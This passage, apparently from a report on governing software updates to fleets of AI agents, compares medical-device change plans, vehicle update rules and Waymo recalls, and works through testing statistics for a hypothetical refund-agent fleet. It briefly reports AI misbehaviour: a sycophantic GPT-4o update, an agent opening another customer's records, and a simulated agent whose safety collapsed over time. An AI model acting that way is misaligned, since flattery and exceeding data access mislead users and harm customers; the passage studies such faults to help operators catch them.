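The method is hardest to apply to shared memory. If agents write 1,000 notes a day, nobody can run an acceptance test on each note before other agents read it. The retailer can approve a form and a set of limits in advance, similar to the boundaries the FDA suggests for automatic changes. Free-text notes have no such limits, so they would have to wait for an evaluation like LinkedIn's weekly one. Medicine has little experience with this. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical agents, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe agents that improve through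 their own clinical experience as an aspiration. They found no current system that fully achieves autonomous operation.

Acceptance criteria also catch only the faults they measure. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so the faulty GPT-4o update would probably have passed under a plan built from the company's existing tests. The FDA partly addresses this problem through monitoring after release, and asks makers how they will respond to unexpected drops in performance and previously unknown risks.

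### Objections to approval in advance

Under a PCCP, the maker judges its own test results. The FDA reviews the methods and criteria beforehand but doesn't intend to reassess changes the maker makes in line with an authorised plan. The maker must still generate the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its quality records, and it risks legal action if it departs from the plan. The retailer's staff would face no such penalty, so someone from outside the team should rerun a sample of the tests.

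Others worry more about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated applications could keep improvements from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could have the same effect. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who have an interest in lighter requirements, but it supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

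The same two questions would help the retailer decide how much testing each change needs. An edit about when to pay justifies full testing, even if the retailer has approved that kind of change in advance, because agents act on it without a person checking each request.

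## How vehicle rules track updates and correct faulty ones

A carmaker can change how every car of a given model brakes or steers by sending out a software update overnight. Regulators control these updates in two main ways. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, they approve each type of vehicle before sale and audit its maker's update process. In the United States, makers can sell and update vehicles without approval, but they must report and correct safety defects.

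### Approval before sale and correction after it

Under type approval, a maker submits a representative vehicle for testing, and a government authority approves the type if it meets technical rules for features such as brakes and steering. The maker can then sell vehicles that match the approved type. A later software update can make a vehicle differ from that type. If a car's steering software changes a year after the tests, for example, the results may no longer apply to it.

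In the US, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles or updates in advance. It investigates possible defects and can order a recall, a formal correction of a safety defect in vehicles already in use. A maker that finds such a defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. The remedy may be a remote software update, so a recalled car may not need to go to a garage.

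Type approval works best when regulators know beforehand which properties to test. The US system lets carmakers release improvements sooner and can deal with faults that no test anticipated, but often only after those faults have appeared on public roads. Like a US carmaker, the retailer with 10,000 refund agents can update its whole fleet without prior approval, but unlike the carmaker, it may not have to report an update that goes wrong.

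For driverless vehicles, the two systems are converging. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, with support from the EU, China, Japan and the United States. Makers must have an audited safety management system, show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road. According to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts relied on these duties more than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. A fixed list of tests can't cover all the situations an automated driver meets, or all the messages an agent might receive from customers.

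### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156 applies to cars, lorries, trailers and some agricultural vehicles that permit software updates. It entered into force in January 2021, and the EU has phased it in since July 2022. The regulation's definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters. By that definition, Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort, from high to medium, would count as an update.

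The regulation requires each maker to have a software update management system (SUMS), a documented set of processes for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. The maker must report changes to the system that affect the certificate. In the UK, auditors interview the people involved as well as assessing the system, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

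This kind of audit covers the process rather than each update, so a maker can release many updates under one certificate. The authority also tests a vehicle to confirm that the maker has implemented its documented measures. At the retailer, an auditor doing the equivalent would trace a recent prompt edit from proposal to release, as well as read the change-control policy.

For each update, the maker must determine whether the update affects anything the authority approved. The maker considers whether it changes a parameter used in the approval, adds or alters a function, or makes earlier test results inapplicable. The maker must also identify other systems that depend on the updated one and assess whether the update affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely.

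Suppose a maker changes how firmly its lane-keeping software turns the steering wheel. Engineers identify the cars that will receive the update and check that it is compatible with the last known software and hardware in each. They then find that the old steering tests don't cover the new behaviour, so the maker must apply to extend its steering approval or get a new one. An update to the car's music player would probably need no approval, but the maker would still have to record why none was needed.

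### Version records and the RXSWIN

The maker keeps a record of every update so that an authority can reconstruct what changed and who assessed it. The table shows the main entries and what the retailer could record instead.

| Record for a vehicle update | Equivalent for the refund fleet |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and the systems or functions the update may affect | Purpose, and the decisions it may affect, such as when agents pay |
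| Configuration before and after, with software versions | Model snapshot, full instructions, settings, tool permissions, memory snapshot and search index before and after |
| Target vehicles, and compatibility with their last known configuration | Agents that will receive the change, and the versions of other components they use |
| Effect on existing approvals, and whether the maker sought a new one | Whether an advance plan covers the change, and who approved it if not |
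| Conditions for installing the update | Whether agents switch immediately or finish their current task first |
| Confirmation that the update passed its checks | Test results, including failed attempts |

The regulation also uses an identifier called the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, so RX79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's steering approval. That software may run on several of the car's computers. The maker keeps a register listing every relevant software version under each RXSWIN, with data such as checksums for detecting alterations. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file is altered.

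An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. When a change to the steering software leads to a new or extended approval, the maker must update the number. If the maker doesn't store the number on the vehicle, it declares the relevant software versions to the authority instead.

An RXSWIN groups software by what it affects. The version number in Claude Managed Agents instead covers whatever the operator has bundled into an agent, and this doesn't include the contents of shared memory. The retailer could create its own "payment version" that lists everything affecting when agents pay, including the memory snapshot and the refund tool's limit. Staff investigating a wrong payment could then see all the relevant versions in one place.

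Deciding what belongs on such a list is much harder for an agent than for a car. Engineers can usually work out which computers control the steering, but almost any text in a model's input might influence a payment. If the retailer updated the payment version after every change that could matter, it would do so thousands of times a day, and staff would learn very little from the number. It could instead keep memory notes about payments out of agents' input, or take one snapshot of the notes a day and list that.

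Regulation 156 also requires a way to verify that the software versions installed on a component match those listed under its RXSWIN. A similar check of Grok's complete input could have shown xAI the outdated instructions behind Grok's July 2025 failure.

The retailer can calculate checksums for its instructions, documents and memory, but not for weights on a provider's servers. For those, it can compare the model's answers over time, or sign a contract that requires the provider to report any change to the weights or serving software behind a model name.

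The authority must keep the formal approval documents for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. Anthropic guarantees much of an agent's memory history for only 30 days. To investigate an old refund, an operator therefore needs to have exported that history before it is deleted and saved the model's outputs before the provider retired the model.

### The 01 series and China's filing rules

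The original regulation sets duties for vehicle types that use an RXSWIN but allows manufacturers to declare software versions another way. In November 2025, the UN forum adopted the 01 series of amendments, which updates the rules for RXSWINs. GlobalAutoRegs recorded the vote as 42 in favour and none against.

Under an interpretation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a maker that updates already registered vehicles must assign an RXSWIN for every type approval it assesses during the update, except for systems for which it plans no software updates. A separate proposal would add software identification to the individual regulations on braking, steering, lane-keeping and other functions.

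Regulators and makers still disagree about parts of this system. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records that an industry representative doubted the value of adding RXSWINs to every regulation and warned of circular references to Regulation 156. Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval may see the maker's register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. An inspector who can read an RXSWIN but can't open the register doesn't know what changed. A customer who sees only an agent's version number has the same difficulty.

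In a joint notice issued in February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator required vehicle makers to file remote updates with the authorities before releasing them. A maker that uses an update to repair a safety defect must also file a recall plan, which makes it harder to pass off the repair as a routine improvement. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, sets technical requirements similar to those in Regulation 156 and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

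### Failed installations and faulty updates

Regulation 156 requires a vehicle to have enough power to finish a remote update and to recover if the update fails. If installing an update while driving might be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the installation.

Before installation, the maker must be able to tell the user the purpose of the update, how it changes the vehicle's functions, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what changed. OpenAI's bare changelog entries for ChatGPT's model in autumn 2026 would not meet this standard.

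If an installation fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, a mode of operation without unreasonable risk. In the refund fleet, the server might stop responding after 7,000 agents have received new instructions, leaving the other 3,000 with the old ones. The software could return all 10,000 to the old instructions or pause automatic payments until the update is complete.

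This duty doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and then behaves badly. The faulty GPT-4o update reached users as planned, and so did Tandem's insulin-pump app. Software can detect a failed installation by comparing checksums, but a faulty update can still have the correct checksum. Someone has to notice the bad behaviour, connect it with the update and decide what to do. One option is to restore the previous version, as Tesla did with a driver-assistance update in 2021.

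For agents, the timing of an update also matters, because it may arrive in the middle of a task. Suppose a refund agent begins a claim under instructions that require a photograph, and halfway through it receives new instructions that require a courier's report instead. The agent might ask for both or neither. The retailer can avoid this by applying new instructions only to tasks that start after the change. An urgent correction to payment rules may justify interrupting claims, but the software should then restart the unfinished ones from the beginning.

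### Waymo's criteria for releasing software

Regulation 156 requires confirmation that an update has passed its checks, but other regulations or the maker must define what counts as passing. Setting that standard is particularly difficult for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, because its software decides everything the vehicle does in traffic.

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes how a company can decide whether a new version of driving software is ready for public roads. It treats the decision as an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after engineers have designed and tested the release. "Absence of unreasonable risk," a term from vehicle safety standards, allows some risk to remain if society would accept it.

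The paper proposes reviewing each release against several criteria instead of one overall safety score. The criteria include cybersecurity, performance in collision-avoidance tests, predicted collision risk and compliance with traffic rules. Serious crashes are so rare that proving safety from crash rates alone would take an enormous number of miles, so Waymo needs other evidence before a release. The paper also discusses who makes the final decision. It cautions that the criteria depend on sound safety management, so another company can't expect the same result just by copying them.

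Separate criteria make it harder for a good average to hide a specific fault. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, notes Waymo's claim that its vehicles are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is little evidence of how the vehicles behave around stopped school buses, since they can pass many illegally without hitting anyone.

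### The school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's vehicles had failed to do so. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin incident, a vehicle stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

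The defect could make a vehicle pass the bus after slowing or stopping for it. A test that checked only whether the vehicle stopped might have missed this. The test would need to continue until the bus retracted its arm and turned off its lights, and some runs would need to include children crossing late.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall for the defect on 10 December (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026), and Waymo's filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*).

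On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall's remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean the remedy failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected vehicle had the new software. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents.

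Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true, since the later incidents might all have happened between November and March, and a further update might have ended them. But a citation requires someone to see a violation and report or penalise it, so a period without citations doesn't prove that the vehicles always stopped.

NHTSA's comparison is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it counts incidents without adjusting for how often the vehicles met school buses. Suppose a fleet illegally passed 10 buses in 10,000 encounters before a fix and 15 in 50,000 afterwards. Although 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the rate would have fallen by 70%, from 10 to 3 per 10,000. Greater publicity could also have led schools to report more of the later violations. Bot Mutiny points out that the total count is hidden, so outsiders can't even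 estimate the rate.

Even a 70% reduction might not be enough for a defect that endangers children. But it would suggest that the fix worked in most situations and that engineers should look for what the remaining incidents had in common. If the rate hadn't changed, they would have more reason to doubt their explanation of the original fault.

### Reporting a defect and checking the repair

In the recall filing, Waymo described the defect to NHTSA and gave a date when it said the fix was complete. NHTSA needed that date to separate the incidents before the fix from those after it. This is a good reason for agent operators to adopt a similar reporting duty, even if the report goes only to an internal safety officer and affected business partners.

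For the refund fleet, a defect report could describe what agents did wrong, which components and versions were involved, how many customers the fault may have affected, and when the repair had reached every agent. The retailer would need a threshold for reporting, since agents make some mistakes every day. It might require a report within five working days if a fault caused at least 100 wrong payments or disclosed anyone's private data. Someone outside the team that runs the fleet should decide whether a case meets the threshold, because the team may be tempted to treat a defect as ordinary error.

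OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o and Anthropic's account of Claude Code's decline contain much of the information such a report needs, but both companies published them voluntarily. An operator could require defect notices in its contract with a model provider. Providers might resist because early reports can be wrong and embarrassing. NHTSA's five-day limit partly addresses this because it starts only when the maker determines that a defect exists, but a maker can delay that determination.

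The report should also state how the operator will check the repair. When Waymo reported that its update was complete, it meant that the update had been installed. NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate nearly a year later. An operator can use its own logs to check much sooner.

Suppose refund agents had been approving one damage claim in every thousand without a required photograph, and the retailer believes a new instruction has stopped this. Software could check whether each approved claim has a photograph attached. If the instruction had no effect, the chance of finding no failures in the next 3,000 damage claims would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A fleet that handles 20,000 such claims a day would get through 3,000 in less than four hours.

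The claims in this check have to resemble those that went wrong. Testing three thousand claims that already have photographs would not show whether agents now ask for missing photographs. The retailer should also replay the original failures and vary their wording. It should continue monitoring for several weeks, because a clean result on one afternoon would be good evidence that the repair helped but weak evidence that it would last, and the fault could return after a change to the model or memory.

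### Keeping vehicles off freeways

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo had reviewed incidents from April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo kept the vehicles off freeways while it worked on a remedy.

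Similar problems recurred in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. One vehicle drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. In another incident, three vehicles entered an active construction zone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents listed in its recall.

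California's motor-vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In late November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and kept them off freeways while engineers developed a lasting fix. A second recall also covered the whole fleet, because vehicles failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. According to Rivers, Waymo had already fixed one of the two problems with software before filing the notice.

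These recalls are so large because the vehicles share software. A recall for a badly made part may include some cars whose part is sound, but all 4,488 vehicles here could have made the same mistake, even though only a few did. Similarly, if the refund agents' shared instructions had a defect, the retailer would have to correct all 10,000 agents, including thousands that had never received the kind of claim that triggers it.

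Restricting use has a major advantage over a quick repair because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Waymo's engineers may not have known exactly why their software misread closed lanes, but a vehicle that never enters a freeway can't drive into a freeway construction zone. The vehicles can also keep working on other streets. However, journeys take longer and the company loses business, which gives it a reason to finish the remedy but also to lift the restriction too early.

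The return of closed-lane incidents in October shows the value of deciding beforehand what evidence will end a restriction. Waymo might, for example, require its software to handle hundreds of recorded and simulated closures, including the layouts involved in earlier failures, and then complete supervised trips near real roadworks. A fixed end date would be a poor substitute because the defect may still be there when the date arrives. The October incidents don't prove that Waymo lifted the first restriction too soon, since the June and November defects may have had different causes and construction sites differ widely.

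The retailer could restrict its agents in a similar way by having the refund tool reject every payment for a damage claim and pass the request to staff.

That would be safe but possibly unworkable. If damage claims made up 20,000 of the fleet's daily tasks and each took a person five minutes, staff would need about 1,670 hours a day, the work of more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts. If only 2,000 of those claims lacked a photograph, handling just those would take about 21 people. The retailer would rely on software to tell the two groups apart, so it should test that software before an emergency and have staff check a sample of the claims that agents still handle.

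It could then lift the restriction one type of claim at a time, starting with claims for cheap products whose photographs are easy to check. If a repaired agent approved even one claim without a photograph, the tool could send all claims of that type back to staff until engineers understood why.

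## Testing an update before release

Before the retailer moves its refund fleet to a new version, it can run that version on test tasks and count the failures. If the new version fails one task in ten, a few dozen tests will very probably expose the fault. If it makes a wrong payment once in 10,000 tasks, a thousand tests will probably all pass, and the full fleet will then make about 100 wrong payments a day.

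### How many test tasks are enough

Suppose each task fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tasks all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

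| True failure rate | Test tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures a day in the full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 |

By the same rule, if 30,000 test tasks produce no failures, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to 100 failures a day.

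Seeing a failure doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the old one may fail just as often. Comparing two low failure rates takes far more testing, as Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years. The formula behind that last figure is

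*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the cars' lower rate. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring an improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are extremely hard to prove. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles.

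The retailer can test an update more easily because refund tasks are quick and wrong payments are more common than fatal crashes. If the old version is known to fail once in 10,000 tasks and the new one fails 20% less often, the same formula gives a test of about 1.2 million tasks, which the fleet handles in a little over a day. But finding a serious failure that occurs once in 100 million tasks would take 300 million tests, even though the fleet would produce one about every 100 days.

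Kalra and Paddock note that a test could be shorter if it only had to show that the new system is at most slightly worse. In this non-inferiority test, which the FDA's intensive-care example also uses, the new version fails unless the results show that it meets that standard. *AgentAssay* (2026) instead defines a regression as a statistically significant decline in quality. That works for its example of an agent whose accuracy at routing support tickets falls from 93% to 71%, because running 100 tasks before and after the update would almost always reveal a decline that large. But a test with too few tasks will rarely find a small decline significant, so under this definition a slightly worse update is more likely to pass if it is tested less.

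### When test tasks mislead

These calculations assume that test tasks resemble the fleet's real work and that the result of one task doesn't affect another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the mix of real demands and their frequencies the operational profile. Changing the mix can greatly alter measured reliability. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on an easier reading test and 55.2% on a harder one. Its overall score would be 87% on a workload with nine easy questions for every hard one, and 59% with the reverse mix.

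Engineers often choose difficult test cases because those expose more faults, but the number of faults found doesn't show how often customers will encounter them. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures per year of use, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

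Difficult cases can still help estimate a failure rate if the retailer weights them by how often they occur. Suppose claims without a purchase date are 1% of real tasks but half of the test, and agents fail on 2% of them and 0.01% of the rest. The unweighted failure rate would be about 1%, but the weighted rate would be 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.03%.

Test results can also depend on how the prompts are written. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only a prompt's format moved the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. The retailer should therefore test with customers' own messages, including misspelt ones, instead of one tidy version of each request.

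Test results are not independent when agents share memory or search results. In an extreme case, 30,000 test tasks might depend on only 300 notes, and the 100 tasks that use each note would all succeed or fail together. The test would then contain only 300 independent trials, and if every task succeeded, that would only show that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

Resetting the memory to the same snapshot before every task keeps tests from affecting each other, but it also hides faults that develop as agents add notes. Shao and colleagues' simulated customer-service agent stayed safe for 50 rounds before its behaviour collapsed, and tests that always began at round one would have missed the collapse. The retailer could run most tests from a fresh snapshot and add some long sequences in which memory accumulates, counting each sequence as a single trial.

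Marking errors can also outnumber rare failures. If the new version fails 3 of 30,000 tasks and the software that marks the tests wrongly rejects 1% of correct results, staff must sort 3 real failures from about 300 false alarms. Payments are easier to mark than conversations, because a program can compare the amount paid with the amount staff approved. Zhao adds that tests of agents must examine their intermediate actions and side effects even when the final answer is right. For example, a refund agent might pay the correct amount after opening another customer's records.

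### Whether the old version's record counts

The old version may have completed millions of real tasks, and ignoring that record seems wasteful. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, makes a similar point about Kalra and Paddock's approach. Developers already have reasons to trust a car before it goes on the road, so the post's question is how much safe driving adds to that confidence.

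*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to assess a replacement system, such as a new safety system in a nuclear plant. The method uses Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates them as test results arrive. An assessor states what is known about the old system's failure rate and how confident they are that the new system is no worse. The method then finds the highest average failure rate for the new system consistent with those beliefs.

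If the old system is known to fail with probability *p*, and the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse is *c*, the worst case before any testing is

1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

If an old system fails once in 1,000 demands and evaluators are 90% confident that the new system is at least as reliable, the new system's worst-case chance of failing on a demand is about 10%. The remaining 10% of doubt allows for a new system that fails every time, which outweighs the old system's good record.

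A few tests remove most of that pessimism. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case failure probability is 11% with no tests, 0.5% after ten successful tests and 0.104% after 1,000. Further successes never bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has given no reason to think that even the old system was better than that. Supporting a stronger claim requires evidence that the old system's failure rate may be much lower.

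Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to use everything believed about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, this method gives about 9 failures per million demands after 100,000 successful tests, whereas the worst case is 26. Successful tests rule out high failure rates, but the rate could still be just low enough for the system to have passed, and the method gives that possibility too little weight.

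Weak confidence in an improvement may not reduce the testing needed. With 90% confidence in an improvement, Littlewood and colleagues needed 100,000 successful tests to support a failure rate of about 1 in 9,000. A standard calculation at 99% confidence, which ignores the old system, needs 40,394. The comparison is rough because the first method limits the expected failure rate, while the second sets a confidence limit. When the assessor was certain that the new system was no worse, the old system's record allowed 100,000 tests to support a claim that would otherwise have needed 175,000.

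The argument also requires the new system to do the same job under the same conditions. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would not subject it to harsher conditions.

For the refund fleet, the claim that an updated agent is no worse than the old one is strongest when the change only adds a safeguard, such as a refund tool that rejects damage claims without photographs. The claim is much weaker for a new model, since every update Sheng and Lu measured broke some answers that had been right. Even with the same model, part of the old agent's record may no longer apply. Zhao lists system prompts, retrieval, filters, caching and routing among the changes that can require a new assessment. The old record still helps in choosing test cases and setting the failure rate to beat, but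 it seldom justifies a shorter test of a new model.

### Slow decline through repeated approvals

A fleet can get steadily worse even if every update passes its test. Suppose the refund agents handle 90% of cases correctly, and the retailer accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. Ten updates in a row could each lose one point, leaving the fleet at 80%. Drug researchers call a similar problem bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

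A harmful update can also pass its test by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Most proposed updates aren't harmful, so the risk is usually lower, but an operator who changes a fleet's prompt weekly will run 20 tests in less than five months.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated both problems with software that sorted patients by whether they had a condition. An update was acceptable if it improved the software's sensitivity or specificity and lowered neither by more than five points.

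In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the developer alternated which measure lost. Each update looked like a reasonable trade on its own, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version over 50 runs.

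| Approval policy | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that improve and decline |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the original version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest version only | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed bio-creep, a gradual decline across successive approved updates, which lowered performance by about seven points. Using only the original version as the baseline prevented this but let later updates undo earlier gains. The strictest policy did well in both simulations.

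That policy tests a new version against each approved version in turn, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It also uses an error budget to keep the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. If 20 tests shared a budget of 0.2 equally, each could have a false-pass rate of only 1%. The chance of approving at least one of 20 harmful updates would then fall from 64% to 18%. Feng and colleagues also tried a version that restores the budget faster when an update proves better than the previous benchmark, but the results were nearly identical in these two simulations.

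Stricter tests delay good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by four points, all the updating policies ended at about 80%. But average specificity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strict policy and 77.0% under the policy that checked only the latest version.

The strict policy failed badly when the better version depended on the time of testing. It ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating, because harmful updates looked good when tested. Refund agents could have the same problem if the retailer tested an update on unwanted presents returned in January and then used it for damage claims in spring. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that control errors under such shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years,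 with automatic approvals in between. Fleets change faster than most medical devices, so their operators would need full reviews more often.

These simulations used simple classifiers, but the problem of choosing a reference version applies to agents too. The retailer could require every update to stay within one point of the best version so far, and use new test cases each time so nobody can tune a prompt to the test. Once the provider retires the best version's model, the retailer would instead need a fixed minimum, such as 89% agreement with experienced staff, and some unchanged cases to show whether the new cases are harder.

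### Testing components together

A new model and a new memory snapshot may each work well with the current fleet but fail together, because models differ in how closely they follow notes. For example, if a new note mentions that customers dislike questions about purchase dates, the new model might stop asking while the old one continues. Testing the new model with the old memory, or the old model with the new memory, would miss this.

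The number of combinations to test is the product of the numbers of models, prompts and memory snapshots. With 3 models, 4 prompts and 5 snapshots, there are 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations. Testing each on 30,000 tasks would take 1.8 million task runs.

The easiest solution is to allow fewer combinations. The retailer can decide exactly which model, prompt and snapshot to release together and test that set in full, along with the fallback set and any mixture that will run during the changeover. The surrounding software can then block agents from starting with any other combination.

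If the retailer hasn't yet decided what to release, it can use pairwise testing, a common method in software engineering. Twenty well-chosen combinations can cover every pairing of model with prompt, model with snapshot and prompt with snapshot. This would find the fault with the note about purchase dates, provided the test cases included missing dates. It could miss a fault that occurs only with one particular combination of model, prompt and snapshot.

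Simulated customers can make this first round cheaper. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service system that compares proposed versions with the current one before real customers use them. To check the simulation, the researchers took 1,000 real conversations from each of four versions of a card-delivery agent and generated 250 simulated ones per version. A language model graded each conversation on five criteria, including whether the agent had checked the customer's details. Even if all 250 simulated conversations were free of failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1.2%, so a test of this size can reject poor versions but can't rule out rare failures.

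The retailer could run 250 conversations on each of 20 combinations, 5,000 in total, and then test the highest-scoring combination on 30,000 new tasks. The final test needs new tasks because the highest of 20 scores is probably due partly to luck.

Operators also need to know when to test again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests, covering important cases and past failures, whenever the model, prompt templates or search ranking changes, or after a major update to the documents. An output fails if it breaks a requirement, such as by introducing a new factual error, but its wording can change. A fleet with shared memory would need another trigger, because its agents change that memory all day. The retailer could run the tests on a nightly snapshot of the memory and let agents read only the last snapshot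 that passed.

### Replaying past tasks

Past conversations make convenient, realistic tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, in which software removes the old model's reply from a real conversation, has the new model write another, and checks the new reply for unwanted behaviour. Repeating this over many conversations predicts a failure rate, which the company can compare with the real rate after release. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews alongside targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

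The predictions have been useful for large changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a summary of the work, reports that in a study of GPT-5.4, replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. If each refund task involved only one message, a failure at that rate would still happen five times a day in the full fleet.

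Replay is harder for agents because their actions depend on the state of other systems. Suppose the retailer replays last month's claim for a broken blender using today's order database, which shows that the customer has already had a refund. The new agent correctly rejects a claim that the old agent correctly paid. To avoid this, the test needs a copy of the database as it stood on the original day, and a refund tool that records payments without making them. The customer's recorded replies may also not fit what the new agent says. If the old agent asked for a photograph and the new one asks for an order number, the retailer can judge only that reply or has to simulate the customer from then on.

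*Chronicle* (2026) offers a partial solution for known failures. Engineers choose which steps of a recorded task to run again with new code, and the software supplies the rest from the recording. It also counts the calls to each recorded step, which helps show when the new run diverges from the old one. In a trial with six recorded failures, these tests detected every failure in the unrepaired code and passed the repaired versions. *Chronicle* can also replay an entire task identically, but this requires the recorded model answers, so it can't test a new model.

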